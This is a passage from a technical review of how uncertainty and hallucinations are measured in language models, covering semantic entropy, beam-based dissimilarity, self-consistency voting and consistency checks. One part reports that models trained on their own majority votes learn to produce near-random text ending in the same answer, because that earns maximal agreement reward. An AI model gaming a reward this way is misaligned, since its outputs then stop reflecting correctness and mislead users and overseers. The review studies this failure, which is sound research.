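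The difference between the two research groups is much larger. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 on sentence-length answers in the *Nature* experiments, but the same version of it averaged 0.59 on sentences in this study, even though all three question sets also appeared in the *Nature* paper. The two studies used different models and graders. Since one method's average differed by 0.20 between studies, a lead of 0.014 between two methods might not recur in a different setup.

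How well a single answer's probability predicts errors depends on which answer is scored. On trivia, the probability of one randomly sampled answer was a much worse predictor than the probability of the greedy answer. Beam search, which gets closer to the most probable answer, improved only slightly on greedy decoding.

### Comparing the top answer with its rivals

Fadeeva and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later, with a different way of using the alternatives. They calculated the average dissimilarity between the top answer and its rivals from a beam search list:

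$$D(y_*) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\big(1 - s(b_i, y_*)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j \mid x)}$$

Here $y_*$ is the top answer, $b_1$ to $b_M$ are the beam search answers, and s is each one's similarity in meaning to the top answer, from 0 to 1. Suppose beam search returns "Canberra" at 0.40, "It's Canberra" at 0.20, "Sydney" at 0.15 and "Melbourne" at 0.05. Dividing by their total of 0.80 gives the two wrong cities weights of 0.19 and 0.06. If they have no similarity to Canberra, D is 0.25.

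Beam search helps most with short answers, where a few wordings hold most of the probability. Up to half of the random samples for short answers were repeats, compared with about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more. Counting repeats gives only a noisy estimate of an answer's probability. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6, the estimate from ten samples has a standard deviation of 0.15, whereas beam search takes the probability directly from the model.

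The disadvantage of beam search is that it misses everything outside its list. Let m be the share of the model's probability that the list holds, and let δ be the difference in average dissimilarity between answers outside the list and answers on it. The error from using beams is then (1 − m)δ. The typical error from M random samples is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of dissimilarity over all the model's answers. Beams are more accurate when

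$$(1 - m)\,\delta < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Fadeeva and colleagues simplify this by setting δ to its maximum of 1 and σ to its maximum of 0.5. For ten beams, the condition becomes m > 0.84. They present this as sufficient for any distribution, but a guarantee would need the smallest possible σ. Suppose ten wordings of "Canberra" hold 90% of the probability and many other cities share the rest. The true dissimilarity is 0.1. The beams estimate it as 0, an error of 0.1, while ten random samples have a typical error of 0.095. The 84% threshold is still a reasonable rule of thumb, but only 22.7% of the trivia questions met it, so the case for beams depends on the experiments.

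Those experiments tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on six question sets (two with no accompanying text, two with passages and two multiple-choice). The main score was the prediction–rejection ratio, which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are discarded first. A score of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is equivalent to discarding the worst answers first, so the scores are not comparable with AUROC.

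| Model | Probability of the top answer | Semantic entropy | Dissimilarity, ten samples | Dissimilarity, ten beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.401 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
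| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Dissimilarity with beams beat both the top answer's probability and semantic entropy on five of the six models. The gains were large for the base models and smaller for the instruction-tuned ones. For the instruction-tuned Qwen, the margins of error (about 0.06) were as large as the gain.

The exception was the instruction-tuned Gemma, where dissimilarity did worse than confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models produce samples that nearly all mean the same thing, which would leave little disagreement to measure. That might explain the result, but dissimilarity did not do worse than confidence on the other two instruction-tuned models.

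### Confidence in a meaning

The two papers disagree less than their results suggest. If similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 for a different one, the average dissimilarity between the top answer and all the model's answers is 1 minus the probability of the top answer's meaning. When the top answer has the most probable meaning, Aichberger and colleagues' argument supports using this score for meanings, though they did not test it. So dissimilarity is close to a confidence score that uses the alternatives to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the top answer. Its success does not show that the rest of the distribution is useful, for example that it helps to know whether the wrong answers are split between two cities or eight.

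Semantic entropy also counts answers by meaning, but it does not depend on which answer the user received. In the earlier example of seven answers for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne, the entropy is 1.16 bits whatever the top answer is. With strict similarity, dissimilarity is 0.3 if the top answer is Canberra and 0.9 if it is Melbourne. This difference matters only when greedy decoding picks a minority answer or when the wrong answers split in different ways, so it may not explain the whole gap in the table.

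A method called semantic density makes a similar comparison with the top answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes it as measuring how much probability lies close to the greedy answer, with a contradictory answer counted as twice as far away as a neutral one. It did not improve on semantic entropy in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), which tested Llama 3.2 1B. On one question set, the AUROCs were 0.760 for semantic density and 0.769 for semantic entropy. On another, both were much lower, at 0.535 and 0.540.

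### Multiplying confidence by disagreement

Roman Vashurin and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that uses both kinds of evidence. CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty of the top answer by its average dissimilarity from the alternatives:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y_*) = -\log p(y_* \mid x) \times D(y_*)$$

For the invented Model A, which gave Canberra 0.6 and three other cities the rest, the score is 0.51 × 0.4, or 0.20. For Model C, which only reworded Canberra, it is 0.92 × 0, or 0. Multiplying lets agreement among the alternatives cancel the low probability of a particular wording. But a model whose alternatives all repeat the same wrong answer also scores 0, however low its confidence.

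In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, CoCoA with beam search scored between 0.345 and 0.615. It beat both the top answer's probability and semantic entropy on all six models. Its score of 0.345 on the instruction-tuned Gemma was the best of any method, but plain dissimilarity did slightly better on four of the other models. CoCoA with ordinary samples also beat both baselines on every model, so the improvement does not depend on beam search. This is the best evidence here that alternatives add something to top-answer confidence, although what they add may mostly be a correction for wording.

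CoCoA can also start from other single-answer scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) lists three simple ones: the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities (G-NLL when the answer is greedily decoded), their average, and the value for the least certain token. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, the average beat the sum on two of the three base models but did worse on every other model, so neither is a safe default.

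### The benchmarks of 2026

Benchmarks from people who did not invent the competing methods might settle this question. The largest, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models. Every sampling method used the same five samples, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

The table shows three of the detectors. Per-token confidence comes from a single answer. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the sampled alternatives support or contradict the top answer.

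| Model and task | Per-token confidence | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, questions | 0.712 | 0.698 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3 8B, questions | 0.666 | 0.626 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3 14B, questions | 0.672 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 0.666 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
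| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 14B, mathematics | 0.776 | 0.611 | 0.616 |

On ordinary questions, confidence in one answer beat both sampling methods for all four models. On mathematics, where the models wrote out their reasoning, SelfCheckGPT beat confidence for three of them. For the fourth, two other sampling methods reached about 0.82, compared with 0.776 for confidence. On problems that require scientific theorems, entropy over sampled wordings beat per-token confidence on every model, by 0.09 to 0.15. So repeated sampling seems more useful when a model has to work through several steps. SelfCheckGPT also beat semantic entropy in seven of the eight rows, which again favours comparing alternatives with the answer given.

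Some of the benchmark's figures may be unreliable. None of the more than 500 scores in its main table is below 0.50, although many are within one point of it. Useless detectors should score below 0.50 about as often as above it, so the researchers may have reversed scores that pointed the wrong way, which would make weak methods look better than they are. For Qwen3 8B, the figures for per-token confidence and for a sampling method are also identical to two decimal places in four of the eight task categories, which looks like an error. The table above doesn't include any of those four categories.

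*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation, in which the model assesses its own answer, did best with an AUROC of 0.688, and agreement among five samples reached 0.638. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of the expected direction. Pooling answers from the three subject areas may have contributed to this reversal, because the rate of false answers differed 37-fold between them. When answers are pooled, a score can look good or bad just because it is higher in one area than in another.

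A method that works well on one model can therefore fail on another. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) found the same variation among sampling methods and got steadier results by combining several of them. They didn't include the plain confidence of the top answer, so their work doesn't show whether adding it would help.

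### Five samples from a model that looked certain

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports that models with up to about one billion parameters can be certain of every token and still change their answer from one attempt to the next. If so, only sampling could reveal their uncertainty. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and tests, the average entropy per token was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. In one example, a model with half a billion parameters answered D to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits over the answers.

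These numbers are hard to reconcile. Mudgal says that every token in such short answers had a probability above 0.999. If so, the chance that three or more of five one-letter samples would differ from D is about one in 100 million, even before accounting for the study's sampling settings. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a likely token even more likely, and kept only the smallest set of tokens that held 95% of the probability. With D at 0.999, that set contains only D, so all five samples should have been D.

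A longer reply does not solve the problem. Uncertainty can add up over many tokens, since 128 tokens at 0.999 each have a joint probability of only 0.88, but truncation would still leave one choice at each step. Averaging could not have hidden a single uncertain letter either. Replies had at most 128 tokens, so an average that rounds to 0.000 bits allows at most 0.064 bits in total, and no token on that path was far from certain.

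The entropies and the samples most likely did not describe the same thing. The software may have computed entropy from different probabilities than it sampled from, used different prompts, or extracted the wrong letter from some replies. Extraction errors could also explain why one model scored 0% and another between 5% and 8% on a test with two options, where guessing would get half the questions right. The paper doesn't resolve the conflict, so the example isn't good evidence that sampling finds uncertainty that token probabilities miss.

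Mudgal also used semantic entropy to decide which questions to send to a larger model. With the best pair of models, this raised accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. But sending any questions to a better model should help, and none of the seven methods in the study chose the same share of questions at random for comparison. Each test used only 20 to 50 questions. One small model, Gemma3 1B, gave the same wrong answers almost every time, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and sending questions to the larger model did not raise accuracy.

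### How the grader can choose the winner

An AUROC depends on which answers count as wrong. If a grader makes mistakes at random, every method suffers equally. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a grader reverses a share p of its marks, the result is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC} \times (1 - 2p) + p$$

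With 10% of the marks reversed, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The order of the methods stays the same, given enough questions.

Grading mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A common word-overlap score gives this reply about 0.3 out of 1, because most of its words are not in the reference, so a grader with a cutoff of 0.5 marks it wrong. The reply's length also lowers its total probability, so a confidence score would be counted as detecting an error even though the answer was correct.

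Santilli, Goliński and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that this affects real comparisons. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* compared eight uncertainty scores using seven grading methods, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the graders compared words or embeddings, but it came last when language models judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed with human annotators more than the other graders did, on a set of 450 answers.

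*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that overlap-based grading exaggerates how well detectors work, but it rates answer length more highly, finding that it can match complex detectors. Length may be a real sign of error for some models, for instance if they write more when they don't know the answer.

This bias could have helped G-NLL. On short answers graded by word overlap, its average lead over the best sampling method in each setting was 0.013. On the same answers graded by a language model, the lead was 0.005. Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include all three of the researchers behind G-NLL, later measured how far a favourable choice of grader could improve each method's standing. These are the shares of test cases in which a method was among the best three of 14:

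| Score | Average of several language-model judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, averaged over tokens | 56% | 67% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, not averaged | 13% | 33% |
| Per-token confidence | 13% | 44% |

Semantic entropy was ahead of G-NLL when several judges graded the answers, but G-NLL was slightly ahead when each method was scored with the grader that suited it best. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over several judges because using only one can add a standard deviation of up to 0.04 to an AUROC, and using four roughly halves it. A deviation of 0.04 is larger than the 0.014 gap between G-NLL and discrete semantic entropy, although that gap is an average over 18 settings and so is steadier than any one result.

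Fadeeva and colleagues' results may be biased in the other direction. They measured dissimilarity with a model trained to judge entailment and graded answers with AlignScore, another model trained to compare texts. If both models tend to misjudge the same kinds of answer, dissimilarity will look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn about such shared errors, but nobody has measured their effect on these results.

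Answer length also affects the comparison. Fadeeva and colleagues limited answers to 20 tokens, and the advantage of beams over samples disappeared at about seven tokens. A name or a date has few possible wordings, so a confidence score that ignores meaning can work well for it. A paragraph contains many claims, and a single probability for the whole text can't show which of them are doubtful.

### Frontier and reasoning models

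The tests that include both kinds of score use models with up to about 70 billion parameters. None includes the strongest models of 2026, so it is unknown whether the same scores would do best on them. The choice of score may also depend on access, because G-NLL and beam search need token probabilities, while comparing replies only requires asking the question several times.

Confidence in the top answer is harder to measure when models reason before answering. The probability of the whole text is a poor measure of it, because a model can word the same reasoning in many ways. The probability of the final answer alone is also a poor measure, because once the reasoning has arrived at "42", the model will usually write "42" with near certainty, even if another attempt would have arrived at 36. That probability mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning above it. Finding out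 whether the model would reach the same answer again requires sampling new chains of reasoning.

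## Agreement between separate chains of reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers may give different answers on different attempts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses this variation to get better answers. Its method, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and returns the most common final answer. The share of chains that end in that answer, called the vote share, can then serve as a measure of confidence.

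The method assumes that correct chains reach the same answer by different routes, while wrong chains give varied answers. In one example, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The model's greedy answer was 40, because it didn't subtract the last 15 miles. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

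Voting among 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school arithmetic from 56.5% to 74.4%. Agreement was a better guide to the right answer than the probability of a chain. On an early version of GPT-3, picking the most probable chain helped much less than voting. On PaLM, weighting each vote by the chain's average token probability gave 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally, because the model gave its chains similar probabilities. Vote share was also closely correlated with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggested using it to estimate uncertainty.

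### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each chain has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. The majority of N chains, where N is odd, is right with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

If p is 0.6, three chains give 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. But p may differ between questions. In each row of this table, a single chain is right 60% of the time on average:

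| Chance that each chain is right | 1 chain | 3 chains | 5 chains | 11 chains | 41 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 59% | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the other four | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If a model's chains are right 60% of the time overall, voting helps a lot when that chance is the same on every question. It lowers accuracy when half the questions mislead the model, because most chains make the same mistake on those questions and outvote the rest. When all chains succeed or fail together, voting changes nothing, and every vote is unanimous even though four in ten are wrong. Real chains come from one model reading one question, so they are likely to share some errors.

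Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways a vote can go wrong. The answer the model gives most often may be wrong, or the sample may happen to favour a different answer. With two possible answers and m chains, the chance that the sample favours the less common one is at most

$$e^{-2m(p - 1/2)^2}$$

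More chains make this chance smaller, but they can't correct an answer that the model usually gets wrong. If p is 0.3, a vote of 41 chains will be wrong at least 96% of the time. The researchers add that a wrong majority can look highly reliable and generally can't be identified without outside information.

Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can find the right answer even when only 30% of chains reach it, provided the wrong answers are diverse. If seven wrong answers get 10% each, the right one will win almost every large vote. But its vote share will stay near 30%, so a vote share isn't a probability of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were underconfident on school mathematics in the same way. The guide also says accuracy always improves with more chains, but this is true only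 when the right answer is the model's most common one.

### Right answers that lose the vote

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often the right answer appears among the sampled answers but loses the majority vote. They gave 150 questions from recent mathematics competitions to three open reasoning models released in 2025, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and took the vote over 16 chains.

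The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 chains was right in 87.7%. In the 9.3% of cases that make up the difference, at least one chain found the right answer but the vote chose a wrong one. These cases account for 43% of the wrong votes, with a margin of error from 32% to 56%. In the other 57%, no chain found the right answer.

Competition answers are hard to guess, so a right minority answer is some evidence that the model can solve the problem. But this is weaker partial knowledge than narrowing a question down to two candidates, because the list may contain several minority answers and a user who doesn't know the solution can't tell which is right. The model may still be able to find the right answer even if it is missing from the list. If each of the 16 chains had a 5% chance of success, all of them would fail 44% of the time.

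Sampling more chains rarely corrected a wrong vote. Ma and Zhang drew eight more chains from the same model and replaced the original answer if at least five agreed on a different one. This changed only 4.5% of the wrong votes, and not always to the right answer. They also had the model write eight programs to compute the answer, and replaced the original if at least six agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Solving the problem by another method seems to be a better check than repeating the same kind of reasoning, although the programs changed only about 4% of answers.

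Varying the prompt can also produce more right answers without changing the result of a majority vote. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, had GPT-4o-mini attempt each programming problem 100 times. Varying the instructions raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 82% to 90%. They found that this benefit can disappear under majority voting, where a right answer counts only if it is the most common.

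### Vote share in newer reasoning models

Ma and Zhang's extra chains also show how well agreement predicts correctness. They report how often the eight new chains backed the original vote, both overall and when the vote was wrong. Combining these figures gives the accuracy of the vote at each level of support:

| New chains that backed the vote | Share of cases | Vote was right |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 48% | 96% |
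| Five to seven | 29% | 83% |
| Fewer than five | 24% | 36% |

A score with only these three levels would have an AUROC of about 0.85, so agreement predicted errors well in this test. But the test covered only mathematics problems with exact answers, and it mixed easier and harder ones. It also didn't measure confidence in the top answer, so agreement can't be compared with it.

Full agreement between chains didn't guarantee a correct answer. In 8% of the cases where the vote was wrong, all eight new chains repeated the wrong answer. The margin of error is wide (2% to 16%) because the wrong votes came from only 57 different questions. Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors like these.

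### The same answer by different reasoning

Self-consistency counts only final answers, so a large vote share doesn't show that the chains agree on anything else. In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues asked PaLM whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city named Albany. Two chains answered no. One named Albany, New York, as the largest, and the other gave populations of 88,000 for the Georgia city and 95,000 for the New York one. The answer was right, but the researchers note that both population figures were somewhat inaccurate.

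Agreement is especially weak evidence on yes-or-no questions, because any two wrong chains must give the same answer, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, two chains with unrelated mistakes will rarely give the same answer.

A model may also know the answer already and write reasoning that doesn't lead to it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on very small sets of problems and had another language model judge whether each chain's steps supported its final answer. On mathematics, many of Llama's right answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which the researchers attribute to memorisation.

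Llama's chains varied more in meaning than Qwen's, but Llama improved less on new problems. Variety was informative only when the researchers counted only the chains whose reasoning supported their answers. The training sets had as few as eight problems, which made memorising easy, so unsupported reasoning may be less common elsewhere. But when it does occur, ten agreeing chains are repeating the same memorised answer and shouldn't count as ten separate solutions.

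Vote counts also treat all wrong answers alike. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, point out that a score based only on the sizes of answer groups can't distinguish a small slip in otherwise correct reasoning from a wrong approach. CoVo, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), uses more of the reasoning. It measures how consistently a chain's intermediate steps favour its own answer and how long answers from other chains remain plausible. This could help distinguish an answer that the reasoning supports from one that appears only at the end, though a model could still reason steadily towards a mistake.

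### Training a model to agree with itself

Since agreement tends to go with correctness, researchers have also used it to train models on questions that nobody has marked. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without giving it the answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 chains of reasoning for a question.
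2. The software treats the most common final answer as if it were correct.
3. Each chain that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training on 32 of the chains makes the rewarded ones more likely.

This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) also reports large gains from majority-vote training, averaging 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and test. A reward that also took account of confidence and the similarity of the reasoning raised the average gain to 21.7 points.

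The gains are surprising because the vote was often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, it picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 5, and of ten chains, three answer 7, one answers 5 and six each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 7, but those six chains still correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Even with 92% of rewards correct, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer whenever the vote is wrong.

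*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers another explanation. Each training step combines updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the right ones add up. In the first training step of Qwen3-4B-Base, the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of the questions where the vote was wrong.

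They tested this by reversing some of the correct marks. Reversing about 20% at random left the direction of training unchanged. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on answer length, most of the useful direction disappeared, and at about 30% the training pointed away from the right answers. Shared errors therefore spoil training for much the same reason that they spoil a vote. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fail on subjects with widespread misconceptions.

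Some of the gains from majority-vote training do not come from the information in the votes. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. Rahman and colleagues found that, without additional preparation, only mathematics-specialised Qwen models benefited from majority-vote training.

### How agreement comes apart from correctness

Training for longer can destroy the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At first it improved about as fast as a version trained on the correct answers. On a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement suddenly rose. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.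 This earns the highest possible reward because all the chains agree.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other Qwen models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training generally succeeds at first and later collapses, but that small training sets prevent the collapse.

The same pressure acts on a single question well before any collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. For example, suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35%, and others 25%. If each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer relative to the rest, these are the probabilities:

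| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At the start, ten samples would probably have shown the disagreement and included the right answer. After ten rounds, ten new samples would almost certainly all give the same wrong answer. The model has learned nothing new about the question, but the majority answer's vote share is close to 100% and the semantic entropy is close to zero. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure, in which training reinforces a wrong consensus.

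The example treats one question in isolation, but Wilson and colleagues' results show that training on other questions can correct the model's answer to it. Even so, their model became more overconfident. At the start, the average share of chains that agreed with the majority vote was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were right. The gap grew to 15 points after 20 steps of majority-vote training, but stayed at 9 to 10 when they trained the same model on correct answers. On a separate set of problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

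Vote share works as a diagnostic only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Training a model on agreement can remove that difference, because it rewards agreement on wrong answers as much as on right ones. Training on correct answers also increases agreement, but it doesn't reward agreement on wrong answers. If training on agreement raises the vote share to 99% on every question, the AUROC falls to 0.5. Even before that point, a user can't tell whether a high vote share arose because separate solutions reached the same answer or because training rewarded agreement.

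Some safeguards detect when right answers are disappearing from the vote and intervene before a wrong majority takes hold. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so it can't independently guarantee that they are right. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of questions with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them starts to fall. The same questions could show whether the model's vote share still separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

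## Consistency when the question is changed

Drawing many answers from one prompt changes only the random seed, so a model that has memorised an answer can repeat it every time without understanding the question. If the model understands, its answers should also stay consistent when someone rewords the question, asks about a consequence of the answer, or asks the model to apply what it has just explained.

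In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) measured how much inconsistency goes undetected when a question is repeated but not reworded. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast 104 events and worded each question in four ways. GPT-4's forecasts for the same event differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases, and GPT-3.5's in 30.8%. Asking the identical question four times showed that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of these large differences.

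### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues put checks of this kind into a general form. Suppose the questions $x_1$ to $x_n$ are related in a way, P, that forces their true answers $y_1$ to $y_n$ to be related in another way, Q:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

If P holds but the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one answer is wrong. This check doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it also doesn't show which of the model's answers are wrong.

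| Check | Example of a failure | What the failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A model names one network when asked where *Homeland* premiered and another when asked where it originally aired | At least one network is wrong |
| Negation | A forecaster gives 50% to Trump becoming president and 70% to someone else becoming president | At least one forecast is wrong |
| Reversed relation | A model names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, then names a different man as her only son | At least one name is wrong, but "I don't know" would prove no error |
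| Linked questions | A forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage | At least one forecast is wrong |
| Probabilities that must add up | A forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election | At least one forecast is too high |
| Judging its own answer | A model offers two words as an example of a slant rhyme, then denies that they are one | Either the example or the judgement is wrong |

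These proofs hold only if the questions are related as claimed. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) left relations such as "shares a border with" out of their consistency score because they can have several right answers. Albania, for example, borders both Greece and Kosovo. Negation is harder to pin down because its reading differs between fields such as law and medicine (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026, *Not What You Meant*). A closed-world reading treats anything the rules don't establish as false, while an open-world reading treats it as unknown. A model that answers "no" to one version of a question and "unknown" to another may have switched readings, so a tester has to specify which reading applies before calling the answers contradictory.

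### Rewording and negation

Elazar and colleagues ran an early paraphrase test. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations and tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. They limited the models' answers to the right kind, such as places for a birthplace.

When a question was worded two ways, BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave the same answer only 61% of the time. It answered 48% of questions correctly in one standard wording, but only 29.5% correctly in every wording. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it filled in "was born in" with Amsterdam, "is native to" with Madagascar, and "is a …-born person" with Luxembourg. Consistency was still some indication of knowledge, since 65% of pairs agreed where at least one wording produced the right answer, compared with 48% where none did.

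Recent models handle simple rewording well and logical rewriting less well. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions with four variants of each. One common variant was the contrapositive, which turns "If it is raining, the ground is wet" into "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Others added a double negation, reversed the question or put it in the passive voice.

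| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had been equally accurate on all five versions and made its errors independently, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time. It handled the passive voice almost perfectly (98.7%), but got both the original and the contrapositive right in only 72.4% of cases.

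Unlike the checks in the previous table, this test is scored against known answers, so five wrong answers that were consistent with each other would still fail. The score therefore combines contradictions with plain errors on harder wordings. For example, with high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", and was wrong every time. It also did this on 24 of the 50 original questions, so excessive caution was part of the problem. Gu and Chen ran the models in April 2026, and newer models may do better.

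Bao and colleagues gave models sets of rules, specified how to read negation, and found a wide gap between open and frontier models. Each open model was sensitive to the order of the rules in more than half of the cases where shuffling them left the logic unchanged. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main test set. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy also differs greatly when the same negation is written as a prefix such as "un-" rather than as the word "not".

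### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

A model can retrieve a fact in one direction but not the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded 30 ways. Some facts put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked questions like who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. Other facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". When asked questions like who directed that film, the model never gave the right name.

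The researchers also found that the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so reading further down its list of answers would not have shown that it had learned the fact. They could see that it had only by asking the question the other way round.

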